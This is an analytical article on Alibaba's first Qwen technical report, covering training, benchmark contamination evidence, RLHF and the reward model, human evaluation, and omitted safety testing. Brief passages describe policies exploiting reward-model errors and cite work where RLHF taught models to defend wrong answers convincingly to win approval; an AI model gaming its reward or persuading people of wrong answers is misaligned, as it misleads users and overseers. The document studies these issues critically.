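# Alibaba's First Qwen Technical Report (September 2023)

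## The models Alibaba released in 2023 and how they scored

Qwen is a family of large language models made by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The name is short for Tongyi Qianwen, Alibaba's Chinese name for its language model and chatbot. Alibaba released the first generation, Qwen-1, in four sizes between August and November 2023. The 59-page *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how the Qwen team built three of the four, along with versions for programming and mathematics.

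A large language model continues text by predicting the next token, which can be a word, a word fragment or a single character. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Qwen-14B has about 14 billion of them. A model trained only to predict the next token is a base model. A chat model is a base model trained further to answer as an assistant. That training often starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example conversations. It may continue with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that score highly on a learned measure of human preference. A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, even when its training data and full training code stay private.

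Alibaba introduced Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023. It released the weights of Qwen-7B on 3 August, opened the chatbot to the public on 13 September and released Qwen-14B on 25 September. The report appeared on 28 September. Qwen-72B and Qwen-1.8B followed on 30 November. The report includes scores for Qwen-1.8B, which outsiders could not yet download, but not for Qwen-72B, the largest model of the generation.

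### Pretraining

The team trained the 1.8B model on 2.2 trillion tokens, the 7B model on 2.4 trillion and the 14B model on 3 trillion. Bai and colleagues say the data included public web documents, encyclopedias, books and code, with much of the text in English and Chinese, but they don't name individual sources or give proportions. The team removed exact and near duplicates, filtered out low-quality and offensive text, and repeated material from sources it rated highly.

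Alibaba also mixed instruction data, meaning tasks written out with their answers, into pretraining, because earlier research had found that this helps a model with tasks for which it has few or no examples. "Base model" is therefore a slightly loose label for Qwen-1. The instruction data also matters when interpreting the scores, because such data can closely resemble a benchmark.

A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read or produce. The team started from an existing open-source vocabulary, added common Chinese characters and words along with some from other languages, and split all numbers into single digits. The resulting vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens. It represents Chinese text in fewer tokens, so the text takes less computation to process.

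Qwen-1's network is a modified version of LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model of early 2023. It uses separate tables of numbers for input and output tokens, which takes more memory but performed better in the team's early experiments. It also adds bias terms to part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, to help with texts longer than those in training. The team's list of modifications also includes several features that LLaMA already had, such as rotary position encoding and the SwiGLU activation function.

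The team trained the models on passages of 2,048 tokens. To handle longer texts, it changed how the models run, without retraining them. The main technique rescales the encoding of token positions as the text grows, and others limit how much earlier text each layer can use. At 8,192 tokens, these techniques cut Qwen-7B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, from about 470 to 3.49.

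### The base models' scores

Bai and colleagues tested the base models on seven benchmarks:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.
- C-Eval is a Chinese counterpart. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Skywork*, a report on a rival Chinese model, count 13,948 questions in 52 disciplines.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps.
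- MATH consists of much harder competition problems.
- HumanEval asks for short Python programs and runs them against tests. MBPP is a similar set of basic programming tasks.
- BBH collects difficult reasoning tasks from a larger benchmark called BIG-bench.

The prompts for most of these benchmarks included a few worked examples before each question (five for MMLU and C-Eval, eight for GSM8K, four for MATH), but those for HumanEval included none. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in 2023, alongside the scores of Meta's Llama 2, the leading open-weight family at the time.

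| Benchmark | Qwen-1.8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.6 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| C-Eval | 54.7 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K | 21.2 | 51.7 | 61.3 | 29.6 | 63.3 |
| MATH | 5.6 | 11.6 | 24.8 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| HumanEval | 17.1 | 29.9 | 32.3 | 18.9 | 29.9 |
| MBPP | 14.8 | 31.6 | 40.8 | 30.3 | 45.0 |
| BBH | 28.2 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 45.6 | 64.9 |

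Qwen-14B beat Llama 2 13B on all seven benchmarks. It also beat Llama 2 70B, a model five times its size, on C-Eval, MATH and HumanEval, though these wins are not equally impressive. C-Eval is in Chinese, and Llama 2 was mainly an English model; even Qwen-1.8B beat Llama 2 70B there. The HumanEval lead of 2.4 points is about four problems out of 164. On MATH, Qwen-14B scored nearly twice as much as Llama 2 70B, which would be the most impressive of the three results if the test questions were not in its training data.

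The comparison was fair to rivals in one respect, since the team used the best score it could find for each, from official results or from the evaluation project OpenCompass. Bai and colleagues slightly overstate the results when they write that Qwen-7B surpassed Llama 2 13B, because it scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks but fell just short on BBH.

### The code and mathematics models

The team built Code-Qwen by continuing to pretrain the 7B and 14B base models on about 90 billion more tokens. It used passages of up to 8,192 tokens because programming work often involves long contexts. It started from the base models because it expected that models trained only on code would be much less useful for general tasks. The team then used supervised fine-tuning in several stages to produce Code-Qwen-Chat.

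HumanEval scores rose from 32.3 for the 14B base model to 45.1 after the extra pretraining and 66.4 after SFT. MBPP scores rose from 40.8 to 51.4 and then only to 52.4. Bai and colleagues do not explain why SFT helped so much more on HumanEval than on MBPP, which also tests Python.

The *Qwen Technical Report* claims that the code models "significantly outperform previous baselines with similar parameter counts", and names OctoGeeX, InstructCodeT5+ and CodeGeeX2. The closest rival in its table is WizardCoder-Python-13B, which is not one of those three. Code-Qwen-Chat-14B beat that model on HumanEval, 66.4 to 64.0, but trailed it on MBPP, 52.4 to 55.6. The claim does not fully hold against the named baselines either. The 7B chat model scored 43.3 on Python problems, below the 6B OctoGeeX's 44.7, although it averaged higher across six programming languages (36.1 to 30.9). The 14B chat model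 averaged 51.9, well ahead of the other open models in that comparison.

GPT-4 scored 86.6 on HumanEval, 20 points more than Code-Qwen-Chat-14B, and 78.3 on the six-language average, 26 points more. "Qwen Technical Report" nevertheless describes the specialised models in its abstract as only "slightly" behind proprietary ones.

To make Math-Qwen-Chat, the team skipped extra pretraining and applied SFT to the base models for 50,000 steps on mathematical questions and answers. It computed the training loss, the error that training reduces, only on the answers. Most of the inputs were exam questions, and the team saw no value in teaching the model to predict the numbers in them, which could be random. Excluding the questions from the loss also made training converge faster in early experiments.

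According to the report's introduction, the Math-Qwen-Chat models "outperform open-sourced models in the same sizes with large margins". On GSM8K, Math-Qwen-Chat-14B scored 69.8, 3.4 points more than GAIRMath-Abel-13B, an open model specialised for mathematics. The 7B model led the corresponding Abel model by 2.8 points. The claim has more support on MATH, where the larger Qwen model scored 24.2 and the larger Abel model 17.3, but Qwen's MATH figures come from a 500-question selection of the test set and the rivals' may not. The unspecialised Qwen-14B base model scored 24.8 on MATH, so specialisation brought no visible gain there, although the prompts and possibly the questions differed. The specialised models' clearest results were on arithmetic, where the 14B model narrowly beat GPT-4 by 85.0 to 83.5, and on Chinese grade-school problems, where it led by 78.4 to 74.0.

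It is unclear whether Alibaba ever published the weights of its specialised code and mathematics models. The report's open-release announcement covers only the 7B and 14B base and chat models, but its mathematics chapter contains the words "We are releasing two versions of this model series". None of Alibaba's dated Qwen-1 releases from August to November 2023 was a code or mathematics model.

### Did the training data contain the test questions?

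A benchmark score means less if the training data contained the questions or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. To reduce this risk, the Qwen team used a 13-gram filter, which deleted any instruction sample that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a test set used in the evaluation. Bai and colleagues write that filtering for every possible task was not feasible, so they made sure to filter for the tasks they reported.

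"Qwen Technical Report" describes this filtering step only for instruction data. Web pages, books and code made up the rest of the corpus, and a web page that reproduces a benchmark question would stay in if nobody checked it. A reworded question can also escape a search for exact runs of text. The filter compared samples with test sets, but GSM8K and MATH also have training sets, which developers may legitimately use, though doing so complicates comparisons with models that weren't trained on them.

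Wei and colleagues checked for this a month after the report appeared. They measured the language-modelling loss of 14 models on the GSM8K training set, the GSM8K test set, and problems GPT-4 had written to imitate them. Loss is low when a model assigns high probability to each actual next token. A model that had trained on none of these sets should have roughly equal losses on all three. Llama 2 13B did, with losses of 1.38, 1.36 and 1.33 respectively. Qwen-7B's losses were 0.64, 1.07 and 1.10, and Qwen-14B's were 0.42, 1.03 and 1.14. Qwen-14B had the widest gap between training and test sets of any model in the comparison.

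Wei and colleagues inferred that the Qwen models, among others, had probably been trained heavily on the GSM8K training set or similar data. The evidence that the test set had leaked is much weaker. Qwen-14B's loss on the test set was 0.11 lower than its loss on imitation GSM8K problems, compared with a difference of 0.51 for another model, Aquila2-34B.

Training on exercises can raise a model's benchmark scores substantially even when no test questions leak into the data. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues gave a partly trained version of their own model one billion tokens of exercises and solutions. Its GSM8K score rose from 6.9 to 40.7 and its C-Eval score from 28.3 to 50.8, while its predictions of ordinary web text got worse. Qwen-1's pretraining also included instruction data, which may explain some of its advantage over Llama 2.

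Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked at MATH as well as GSM8K, and at 31 models, including the three Qwen-1 models in the report. They joined each question to its answer, cut the text at five random points and checked whether the model's next five tokens matched the original exactly. Then they did the same with three paraphrases of each problem, which ChatGPT had written. A model that has memorised the wording should do much better on the originals. These are the percentages of exact matches, originals first and paraphrases second:

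| Model | GSM8K training | GSM8K test | MATH training | MATH test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 61.3 / 29.0 | 38.7 / 27.2 | 47.3 / 33.4 | 39.9 / 32.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 38.5 / 21.5 | 22.3 / 20.4 | 58.1 / 39.0 | 53.0 / 37.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 48.2 / 23.9 | 25.6 / 21.7 | 66.9 / 44.0 | 61.4 / 42.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.4 / 14.5 | 15.0 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 22.9 | 24.8 / 23.5 |

On GSM8K, the two larger Qwen models repeat the pattern that Wei and colleagues found, with a big gap on the training set and a small one on the test set. On MATH, however, Qwen-14B has a 19-point gap on the test set, nearly as wide as its gap on the training set and the widest test-set gap of all 31 models. Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.8B have the second and third widest.

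Training on one set of problems can make a model better at predicting similar ones, so a gap on the test set does not by itself prove leakage. Xu and colleagues measured this spillover by training another model, Mistral-7B, on 1,000 MATH problems. The gap grew to about 10 points on those problems and to only 4 on problems outside the training data. Qwen-14B's 4-point gap on the GSM8K test set could plausibly be spillover. Its 19-point gap on the MATH test set is hard to explain that way, though comparisons between models with different training are rough. Xu and colleagues also found 25 MATH test problems for which Qwen-1.8B correctly predicted every sampled run of five tokens.

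Xu and colleagues stress that their measurements do not show cheating, and an unfiltered web copy would be enough to produce them. The measurements also do not show how many points Qwen-14B gained. The model still failed three quarters of the MATH problems, so familiar wording did not guarantee a correct answer. But its 24.8 is the least reliable of the headline scores, and its win over Llama 2 70B on that benchmark deserves little weight.

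### Later generations

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes broader filtering for Alibaba's next models, covering both pretraining and post-training data. The team removed a training text if the longest sequence of tokens it shared with a test item, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, had at least 13 tokens and covered at least 60% of the shorter text. It also recomputed scores after excluding test items that still shared a 13-gram with the training data. The developers of the next generation's mathematics models went further. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) reports that they checked pretraining data against GSM8K and MATH, and removed problems from existing training sets that closely resembled test questions.

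Outside tests still found signs of leakage. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) shuffled the answer options of multiple-choice questions and checked whether a model gave one order an unusually high probability. The five models with the most suspected leakage on C-Eval were all Qwen1.5 or Qwen2 models. That ranking used the version of the method that allows for shuffled options in the training data. In validation, this version did no better than chance when a model had trained on the questions only once. The result is suggestive, and it concerns successors of the models in the 2023 report.

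The evidence on Qwen2.5 is stronger for mathematics. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-question selection from the MATH test set, and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remainder exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, both models completed none of the problems exactly. The Qwen model also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, often when the text it was given didn't include the actual question.

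Several groups had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when the rewards in reinforcement learning were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500, but on newly generated arithmetic problems, the models improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. Wu's group concluded that random rewards had mostly helped the models retrieve answers they had memorised.

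Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, audited the completion test. A model can complete some problems it has never seen because their endings are predictable, especially when only a few words remain. Scoring that accepts near matches therefore produces false positives. Exact matching from the first 60% of a problem produced none on the 60 recent competition problems used as a control, so the main finding about Qwen2.5-Math-7B still holds. Anand then counted a completion as suspicious only if models from other families typically failed on the same problem. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's completions were still suspicious on 11.4% of MATH-500 problems.

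The evidence on Qwen3 is less clear. Wu and colleagues report memorisation similar to that of Qwen2.5, while the two small Qwen3 models in Anand's audit scored 0.6% and 1.4%. But a low figure is weak evidence of clean data, because Anand got similarly low figures for models that another company, DeepSeek, had built by further training Qwen2.5-Math models, the family with the strongest signs of memorisation. Later training can apparently remove word-for-word recall while leaving some of the benefit.

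*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a different test, which counts a question as memorised if showing the model other questions from the same benchmark makes that question less probable. The test flagged 45.9% of MATH and 28.2% of GSM8K for Qwen3-4B, compared with 14.9% and 1.3% for an older model whose training data predates both benchmarks. The figures were higher for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 51.2% and 34.9%, and for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, at over 70% on each benchmark.

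## How Qwen-Chat was trained on demonstrations and human preferences

A base model given a question may answer it or continue with more questions, since both are plausible text. Alibaba's team turned its base models into assistants in two stages. Supervised finetuning (SFT) produced Qwen-Chat, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then produced an improved version, Qwen-Chat-RLHF.

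### Supervised fine-tuning

Bai and colleagues describe the SFT data only in outline. It consisted of annotated conversations in several styles. Some were about violence, bias and pornography, and were included to make the model safer. The team left out examples that followed fixed prompt templates because it thought they could limit how well the model generalises.

A language model reads a conversation as one long text, so the text needs markers to show where each turn begins and ends. Anthropic had used the ordinary words "human" and "assistant" as labels, but a model can confuse these with the same words elsewhere in the text. The Qwen team chose ChatML, a format from OpenAI that puts one special token at the start of each turn and another at the end, and labels the speaker as system (for standing instructions), user or assistant. The special tokens never occur in pretraining text, so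 the model can't mistake them for anything else.

As with Math-Qwen-Chat, the team computed the loss only on the assistant's words. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or 512,000 sequences counting repeats. With a maximum of 2,048 tokens per sequence, that is about a billion tokens at most, compared with 3 trillion in the pretraining of Qwen-14B. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, peaked at 1/150 of its pretraining peak. Bai and colleagues do not give the number of distinct conversations, so the model may have seen the same ones many times. Such repetition isn't necessarily a flaw, since OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that further passes over the data improved human ratings even though SFT models began to overfit after the first.

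The next table lists the base models' 2023 scores first and the chat models' second, with the same number of worked examples in the prompt for both. According to the introduction to the *Qwen Technical Report*, the chat results come from the SFT models.

| Benchmark | 1.8B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.6 / 43.9 | 58.2 / 57.0 | 66.3 / 66.5 |
| C-Eval | 54.7 / 50.3 | 63.5 / 59.3 | 72.1 / 71.7 |
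| GSM8K | 21.2 / 19.5 | 51.7 / 54.1 | 61.3 / 59.3 |
| HumanEval | 17.1 / 14.6 | 29.9 / 37.2 | 32.3 / 43.9 |
| BBH | 28.2 / 25.0 | 45.0 / 46.7 | 53.4 / 58.7 |

The 14B model got much better at programming and somewhat better at BBH's reasoning tasks, but its other scores barely changed. The 1.8B model got worse on all five benchmarks. Bai and colleagues doubt that such benchmarks can measure a chat model properly.

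The SFT data also included about 2,000 examples of tool use, which Qwen largely generated itself. The team showed the model a few examples, had it write more, filtered the results with rules and human annotators, trained the model on what remained, and repeated the process. On the team's own Chinese test, which used tools absent from the training data, Qwen-14B-Chat chose the right tool 98% of the time and GPT-4 95%. Qwen-14B-Chat called a tool needlessly in 2.4% of cases, compared with 15% for GPT-4 and 75% for GPT-3.5. Bai and colleagues concede that the test may be too easy. The Qwen Team's *Introducing Qwen1.5* (2024) reports that, on the same benchmark, GPT-4 chose the right tool more often than the newer Qwen1.5-14B-Chat (98.0% to 93.1%), although it still made more needless calls. In 2023, GPT-4 also solved more mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, 82.8% to Qwen-14B-Chat's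 58.4%.

### The reward model

The team considered SFT prone to overfitting and thought it might limit a model's creativity and ability to generalise. RLHF trains a model using answers it generates itself. People can't read every answer during training, so a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers gives each new one a single score.

The team built its reward model from a pretrained Qwen model of the same size, adding a layer that outputs a score at the end of the answer. They trained it first on a very large set of comparisons, whose origin Bai and colleagues do not give, and then on comparisons with better annotation. For the second set, Qwen models of different sizes, with different sampling settings, answered each prompt, because annotators find varied answers easier to tell apart. Annotators scored the answers under a standard guideline, and the team used the scores to form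 comparison pairs.

To get a good mix of prompts, the team balanced them across about 6,600 tags. The method comes from *#InsTag*, by Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), all eight of whom also co-wrote the *Qwen Technical Report*. They took requests from a collection of open datasets and asked ChatGPT to tag each one with the intentions behind it. A request for code with a particular output format and error handling would get several tags. ChatGPT produced over 100,000 distinct tags, which they reduced to 6,587 by dropping rare ones and merging variants. *#InsTag* counts a dataset as diverse if its requests cover many of the tags, and as complex if they have many tags on average.

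Lu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on 6,000 diverse and complex examples scored higher on MT-Bench than others trained on far more data. This supports the method for choosing supervised fine-tuning data. Bai and colleagues published no comparison with a simpler way of choosing prompts, so it is unknown whether the method also improved Qwen's reward model.

They don't print the reward model's loss function either. The standard one, which appears in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), is:

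loss = −log sigmoid(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

The sigmoid function turns the gap between the scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 1 point lower, the loss rises to 1.31. Training therefore pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.

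Only the gap between scores matters here, so adding 10 points to every score would change nothing. In reinforcement learning, however, the reward model scores each answer on its own, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. To deal with the scores' arbitrary starting point, the Qwen team normalised rewards against their running mean.

The team then measured how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

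| Comparisons | After first round (%) | After second round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Helpful-base | 62.68 | 74.78 |
| Qwen Helpful-online | 61.62 | 69.71 |
| Anthropic Helpful-base | 76.52 | 73.98 |
| Anthropic Helpful-online | 65.43 | 64.57 |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.60 | 69.99 |
| Stanford SHP | 60.05 | 60.10 |
| OpenAI PRM800K | 70.59 | 70.52 |

The second round raised the reward model's accuracy by 12 points on one set of Qwen's own comparisons and by 8 on the other. It lowered accuracy slightly on both of Anthropic's sets and barely changed it elsewhere. The reward model apparently learned what Qwen's annotators liked about Qwen's answers, which did not help it predict other people's judgments of other models. That may be acceptable for training Qwen, but it makes the reward model a poor measure of what people prefer in general.

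The reward model agreed with annotators on 69.71% of the pairs in Qwen Helpful-online. This is probably its most relevant result, because the set includes answers from models that had already gone through RLHF, which are closer to the ones the reward model must score as training proceeds.

### Reinforcement learning

The team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the reward in small steps. It involves four models:

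- The policy model is the chat model in training, which writes the answers.
- The reward model scores them.
- The value model predicts how much reward to expect.
- The reference model stays fixed, so that the team can measure how far the policy has drifted from it. In InstructGPT, this was the SFT model.

For each query, the team sampled two answers from the policy, a method that worked better in its internal tests. PPO makes an answer more probable if its reward exceeds the value model's prediction, and less probable if the reward falls short. Bad predictions would therefore misdirect the training, so the team trained only the value model for the first 50 steps, giving it time to adapt to the reward model before the policy was updated.

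The policy generated its answers by choosing each token from only the most probable options, which together made up 90% of the probability. This reduced variety slightly, but Bai and colleagues found that the reward rose faster and ended up higher.

A policy that chases reward without restraint can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy drifts from the reference model. For a single answer, the standard formula comes to:

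reward − coefficient × log(probability under policy ÷ probability under reference)

Qwen's coefficient was 0.04. Suppose the policy is about 3.3 million times as likely as the reference to write a particular answer, which makes the logarithm 15. The penalty is then 0.04 × 15 = 0.6, so the answer needs more than 0.6 points of extra reward to outweigh it. In a 100-token answer, a ratio that large requires an average increase of only 16% in each token's probability. On the scale of the pairwise loss, a 0.6-point lead means a predicted chance of about 65% that the answer is preferred, though the team's normalisation may have changed that scale.

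Training on human preferences can also make a model worse at other things, a loss known as the alignment tax. OpenAI's team had seen InstructGPT's scores fall on public language benchmarks, and tried to fix this by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into PPO. The Qwen team did the same. They say the KL penalty was enough to protect abilities such as common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but they don't claim this for code and mathematics, where the pretraining updates presumably mattered most.

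Giving these updates too much weight overrides the reward and keeps the model from learning the preferences, while giving them too little does not reduce the tax much. The team also needed far more pretraining data than PPO data for the method to work. Bai and colleagues report neither the weight they chose nor any benchmark scores for the RLHF models, so readers cannot tell how large the tax was.

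Alibaba still had the problem with the next generation, Qwen1.5. A model card said that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, had improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. Alibaba promised a fix "in the very near future". JustinLin610 later deleted both sentences from the card in *Update README.md*.

### The human evaluation

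For human evaluation, the team collected 300 instructions in Chinese covering knowledge, language understanding, creative writing, coding and mathematics. It gathered answers from the SFT versions of Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, the RLHF version of the 14B model, and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three annotators then ranked the answers to each instruction by helpfulness, informativeness, validity and other factors.

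The RLHF model beat both SFT models but fell behind GPT-4. Bai and colleagues call its lead over the SFT models significant, but their text gives no percentages. They also don't say how often the annotators agreed, or whether the annotators knew which model had written each answer. The useful comparison is between the two 14B models because they are the same size, and it is decent evidence that the reward model captured something the annotators liked.

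Human judges may have preferred some answers partly because they were longer. The appendix to the *Qwen Technical Report* prints nine instructions with every model's answer and an Elo rating for each, a score based on wins and losses against the other answers. In one example, the models had to say what Peking University was before it took that name. GPT-4 replied in one correct sentence, that it was the Imperial University of Peking, and got 955. The RLHF model gave the same answer at roughly ten times the length, adding a list of early subjects and some later history, and got 1090. Under the usual Elo formula, the longer answer should beat the shorter one a little over two thirds of the time.

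The four correct answers to this question rank exactly in order of length. So do the correct answers to two other factual questions, one about the world's tallest surviving wooden tower and one about how to write a phrase in pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese. On the pinyin question, the RLHF model ranked first with an answer that also explained what pinyin is, which the user had not asked.

The tower question shows a drawback of this. All the Qwen models correctly named the Yingxian pagoda in Shanxi province, but the RLHF model falsely added that it was a UNESCO World Heritage site. The pagoda was still only on China's tentative list a year later, according to *The World Heritage Tentative List (2013) of Shanxi Province* (2024), which does confirm the date of 1056 and height of 67.31 metres that the model gave. The answer with the false detail still got the highest rating, 1060, just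 ahead of the 14B SFT model's 1055. GPT-4's short, correct answer got 1040.

The annotators did not always prefer longer answers. GPT-4's supermarket joke was shorter than the RLHF model's but scored 1144 to its 986. When a user asked why a program gave wrong answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found the bug and each scored at least 1090, while the RLHF model gave a confident but wrong diagnosis and scored 992. So the annotators seem to have marked down plainly wrong answers and favoured detail when several answers were right.

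Nine hand-picked examples can't settle this, and the two mathematics cases should be left out. Both cases have the same ratings, although the 14B SFT model and GPT-4 each got one problem wrong and the other right. Either the ratings don't belong to the individual answers or someone copied them by mistake.

Other research makes the suspicion about length more plausible. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and Xu, 2023) found that most of the increase in reward in three RLHF settings came from longer answers, and that a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvements over SFT. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects later evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in human data. It also cites work in which RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers more convincingly, so that human approval rose while correctness barely changed.

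A preference for longer answers is sometimes justified, though. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often want detail, which takes space. Qwen's annotators judged answers partly on informativeness, so some reward for length was part of the design. Average answer lengths, or a comparison of answers of similar length, would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Bai and colleagues provide neither. The Qwen Team did address length in 2024, reporting that Qwen1.5's answers on a benchmark with AI judges were about as long as GPT-4's.

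### The missing RLHF models

Outsiders could not repeat the human evaluation with the best Qwen model it tested. Alibaba's code repository for Qwen-1 lists the RLHF models as not released. The announcement in the *Qwen Technical Report* names only "Qwen-Chat", without the RLHF suffix, and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen 7B Chat Int4* model card says only that the chat model was "trained with alignment techniques", which could refer to either training stage. It is unclear whether Alibaba ever published the RLHF weights.

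The chat models that people downloaded in September 2023 were therefore probably the SFT versions, which had lost to the RLHF model in Alibaba's own test. The abstract claims that the chat models, "particularly those trained using" RLHF, are highly competitive, but nobody outside Alibaba could check the part about RLHF. In February 2024, Alibaba released the Qwen1.5 chat models, which it had trained on human preferences with DPO and PPO.

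## What the report says about safety and what it omits

The Qwen-1 report mentions the safety of the models three times in 59 pages, never for longer than a sentence. Bai and colleagues list "models for identifying potentially offensive or inappropriate content" among their filters for pretraining data. In the passage on SFT, they say they prioritised safety by annotating data on "violence, bias, and pornography". The introduction includes the word "safety" in a list of topics that the fine-tuning data covered.

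Bai and colleagues don't say what counted as offensive in the pretraining data, how much text the filter removed, or whether it worked as well in Chinese as in English. A filter like this can miss harmful text and remove harmless text, such as text about sexual health. They don't report how often it made either error, so nobody outside the team can judge how well it worked.

The account of the SFT data leaves out even more. It doesn't include the number of safety examples, the rules for annotators or a description of the answers the model was meant to learn. A user might ask about a historical massacre, request a fight scene for a novel or seek instructions for an attack. All three requests involve violence, and a developer has to decide which the model should answer, which it should refuse and how it should handle cases in between. Alibaba's team must have made such decisions, at least implicitly,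 but did not publish them.

The report gives much more detail than this about tool use, including the rate of needless tool calls. It does not give the equivalent figure for safety, which would be how often a model refuses harmless requests.

### What the team measured

The reward model's seven test sets cover helpfulness, summaries, forum posts and steps in mathematical solutions. None tests harmlessness, although Anthropic had published harmlessness comparisons in the same collection as the helpfulness comparisons the team used.

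It is hard to guess how RLHF affected the model's safety. If a reward model has learned only what makes an answer helpful, it may score detailed instructions for something dangerous above a refusal. Alibaba may have told annotators to mark down harmful answers, but it did not publish its annotation guideline.

The human evaluation also did little to test safety. The annotators' criteria included "other relevant factors", which could cover harm, but few of the 300 instructions are likely to have invited a harmful answer. The appendix adds results on 14 datasets of exam questions, knowledge, language understanding and reasoning, but none on toxic language, social bias or misuse. The report describes no red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful output from a model.

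The report has no limitations section. Bai and colleagues admit some weaknesses in their tests and call for a more rigorous comparison with GPT-4, but these comments concern only the models' abilities. The conclusion expresses hope that open access will "foster collaboration and innovation" and does not discuss misuse.

Developers who downloaded the weights had no published safety results to rely on and would have had to run their own tests. Alibaba may have done safety testing that it didn't report, since it had opened a chatbot to the public two weeks earlier and had obvious reasons to test it. The models may also have behaved reasonably well.

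### What Meta and Baichuan disclosed

Meta published a report on its open-weight Llama 2 models in July 2023, and the Chinese company Baichuan published one on its open-weight Baichuan 2 models in September. The Qwen team cited both reports and compared its own models with Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, so it had seen other ways of reporting on safety.

Meta's team describes three automatic tests in *Llama 2* (2023):

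- TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, finance, law and politics. It measures whether answers are both true and informative.
- ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless sentences about 13 minority groups. A classifier then measures how toxic the model's own text is.
- BOLD has 23,679 prompts from English Wikipedia about race, gender, religion, political ideology and profession. It compares the sentiment of what the model writes about different groups.

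Meta also trained a separate reward model for safety, and more than 350 people took part in its red-teaming.

Baichuan is the closer comparison because it was also a Chinese company, with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. According to *Baichuan 2* (2023), it filtered violence, pornography, racial discrimination and hate speech out of its pretraining data. It also collected several million web pages from reputable sites on subjects such as law, policy and traditional virtues, and trained on them more often.

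For Baichuan's chat models, ten people with experience in internet security wrote the first safety prompts, which led to about 1,000 annotated examples. They then supervised 50 outside annotators, who attacked an early version of the model with 200,000 prompts, using six types of attack across more than 100 categories. Finally, the team used a reward model that combined helpfulness with harmlessness. Baichuan reports that this safety training made answers less harmful and left their helpfulness largely unchanged.

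Baichuan published two sets of scores. On ToxiGen, where lower is better, its 13B base model scored 11.48 and Llama 2 13B scored 13.24. For the chat models, the company built its own test. People wrote 1,400 prompts in seven categories, then a model generated more and people cleaned up the results, bringing the total to 70,000. The next table separates one category, "sensitive topics", from the average of the other six. Higher scores are safer.

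| Chat model | Sensitive topics (%) | Average of other categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 13B | 87.1 | 99.1 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 78.2 | 98.1 |
| ChatGLM 2 6B | 61.8 | 98.1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 61.0 | 98.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.4 | 98.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.9 | 97.3 |

Baichuan's lead comes almost entirely from sensitive topics, which in China probably means largely politics. In the other categories, which include discrimination, illegal content and health, every model in the table scored above 97%, so the test doesn't distinguish the models very well. Baichuan also designed the test and chose its categories, which gave its models a built-in advantage.

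These results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they first appear, but readers can see why because they know the categories, the number of prompts and the scores of rival models, and can object to any of them. Qwen-1's report gives readers no comparable information to examine.

### Did such small models need safety tests?

The best defence of the report's brevity on safety is that Qwen-1 added little to existing risk. Anyone could already download Llama 2 70B, which beat Qwen-14B on four of the seven main benchmarks, and GPT-4 was far stronger than either. Someone looking for help with a serious crime would have gained little from Qwen-14B. By this argument, an extensive study of misuse would have been excessive for a 14-billion-parameter model.

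The argument is somewhat convincing for English but weaker for Chinese, since Qwen-14B scored 13 points higher on C-Eval than any rival open base model in the report's main comparison. The argument also covers only deliberate misuse. A small model can insult minorities or give a distressed user bad advice, whether or not a stronger model exists. Testing for some of these problems would have taken little effort, since ToxiGen was public and Baichuan had run it on models of similar size.

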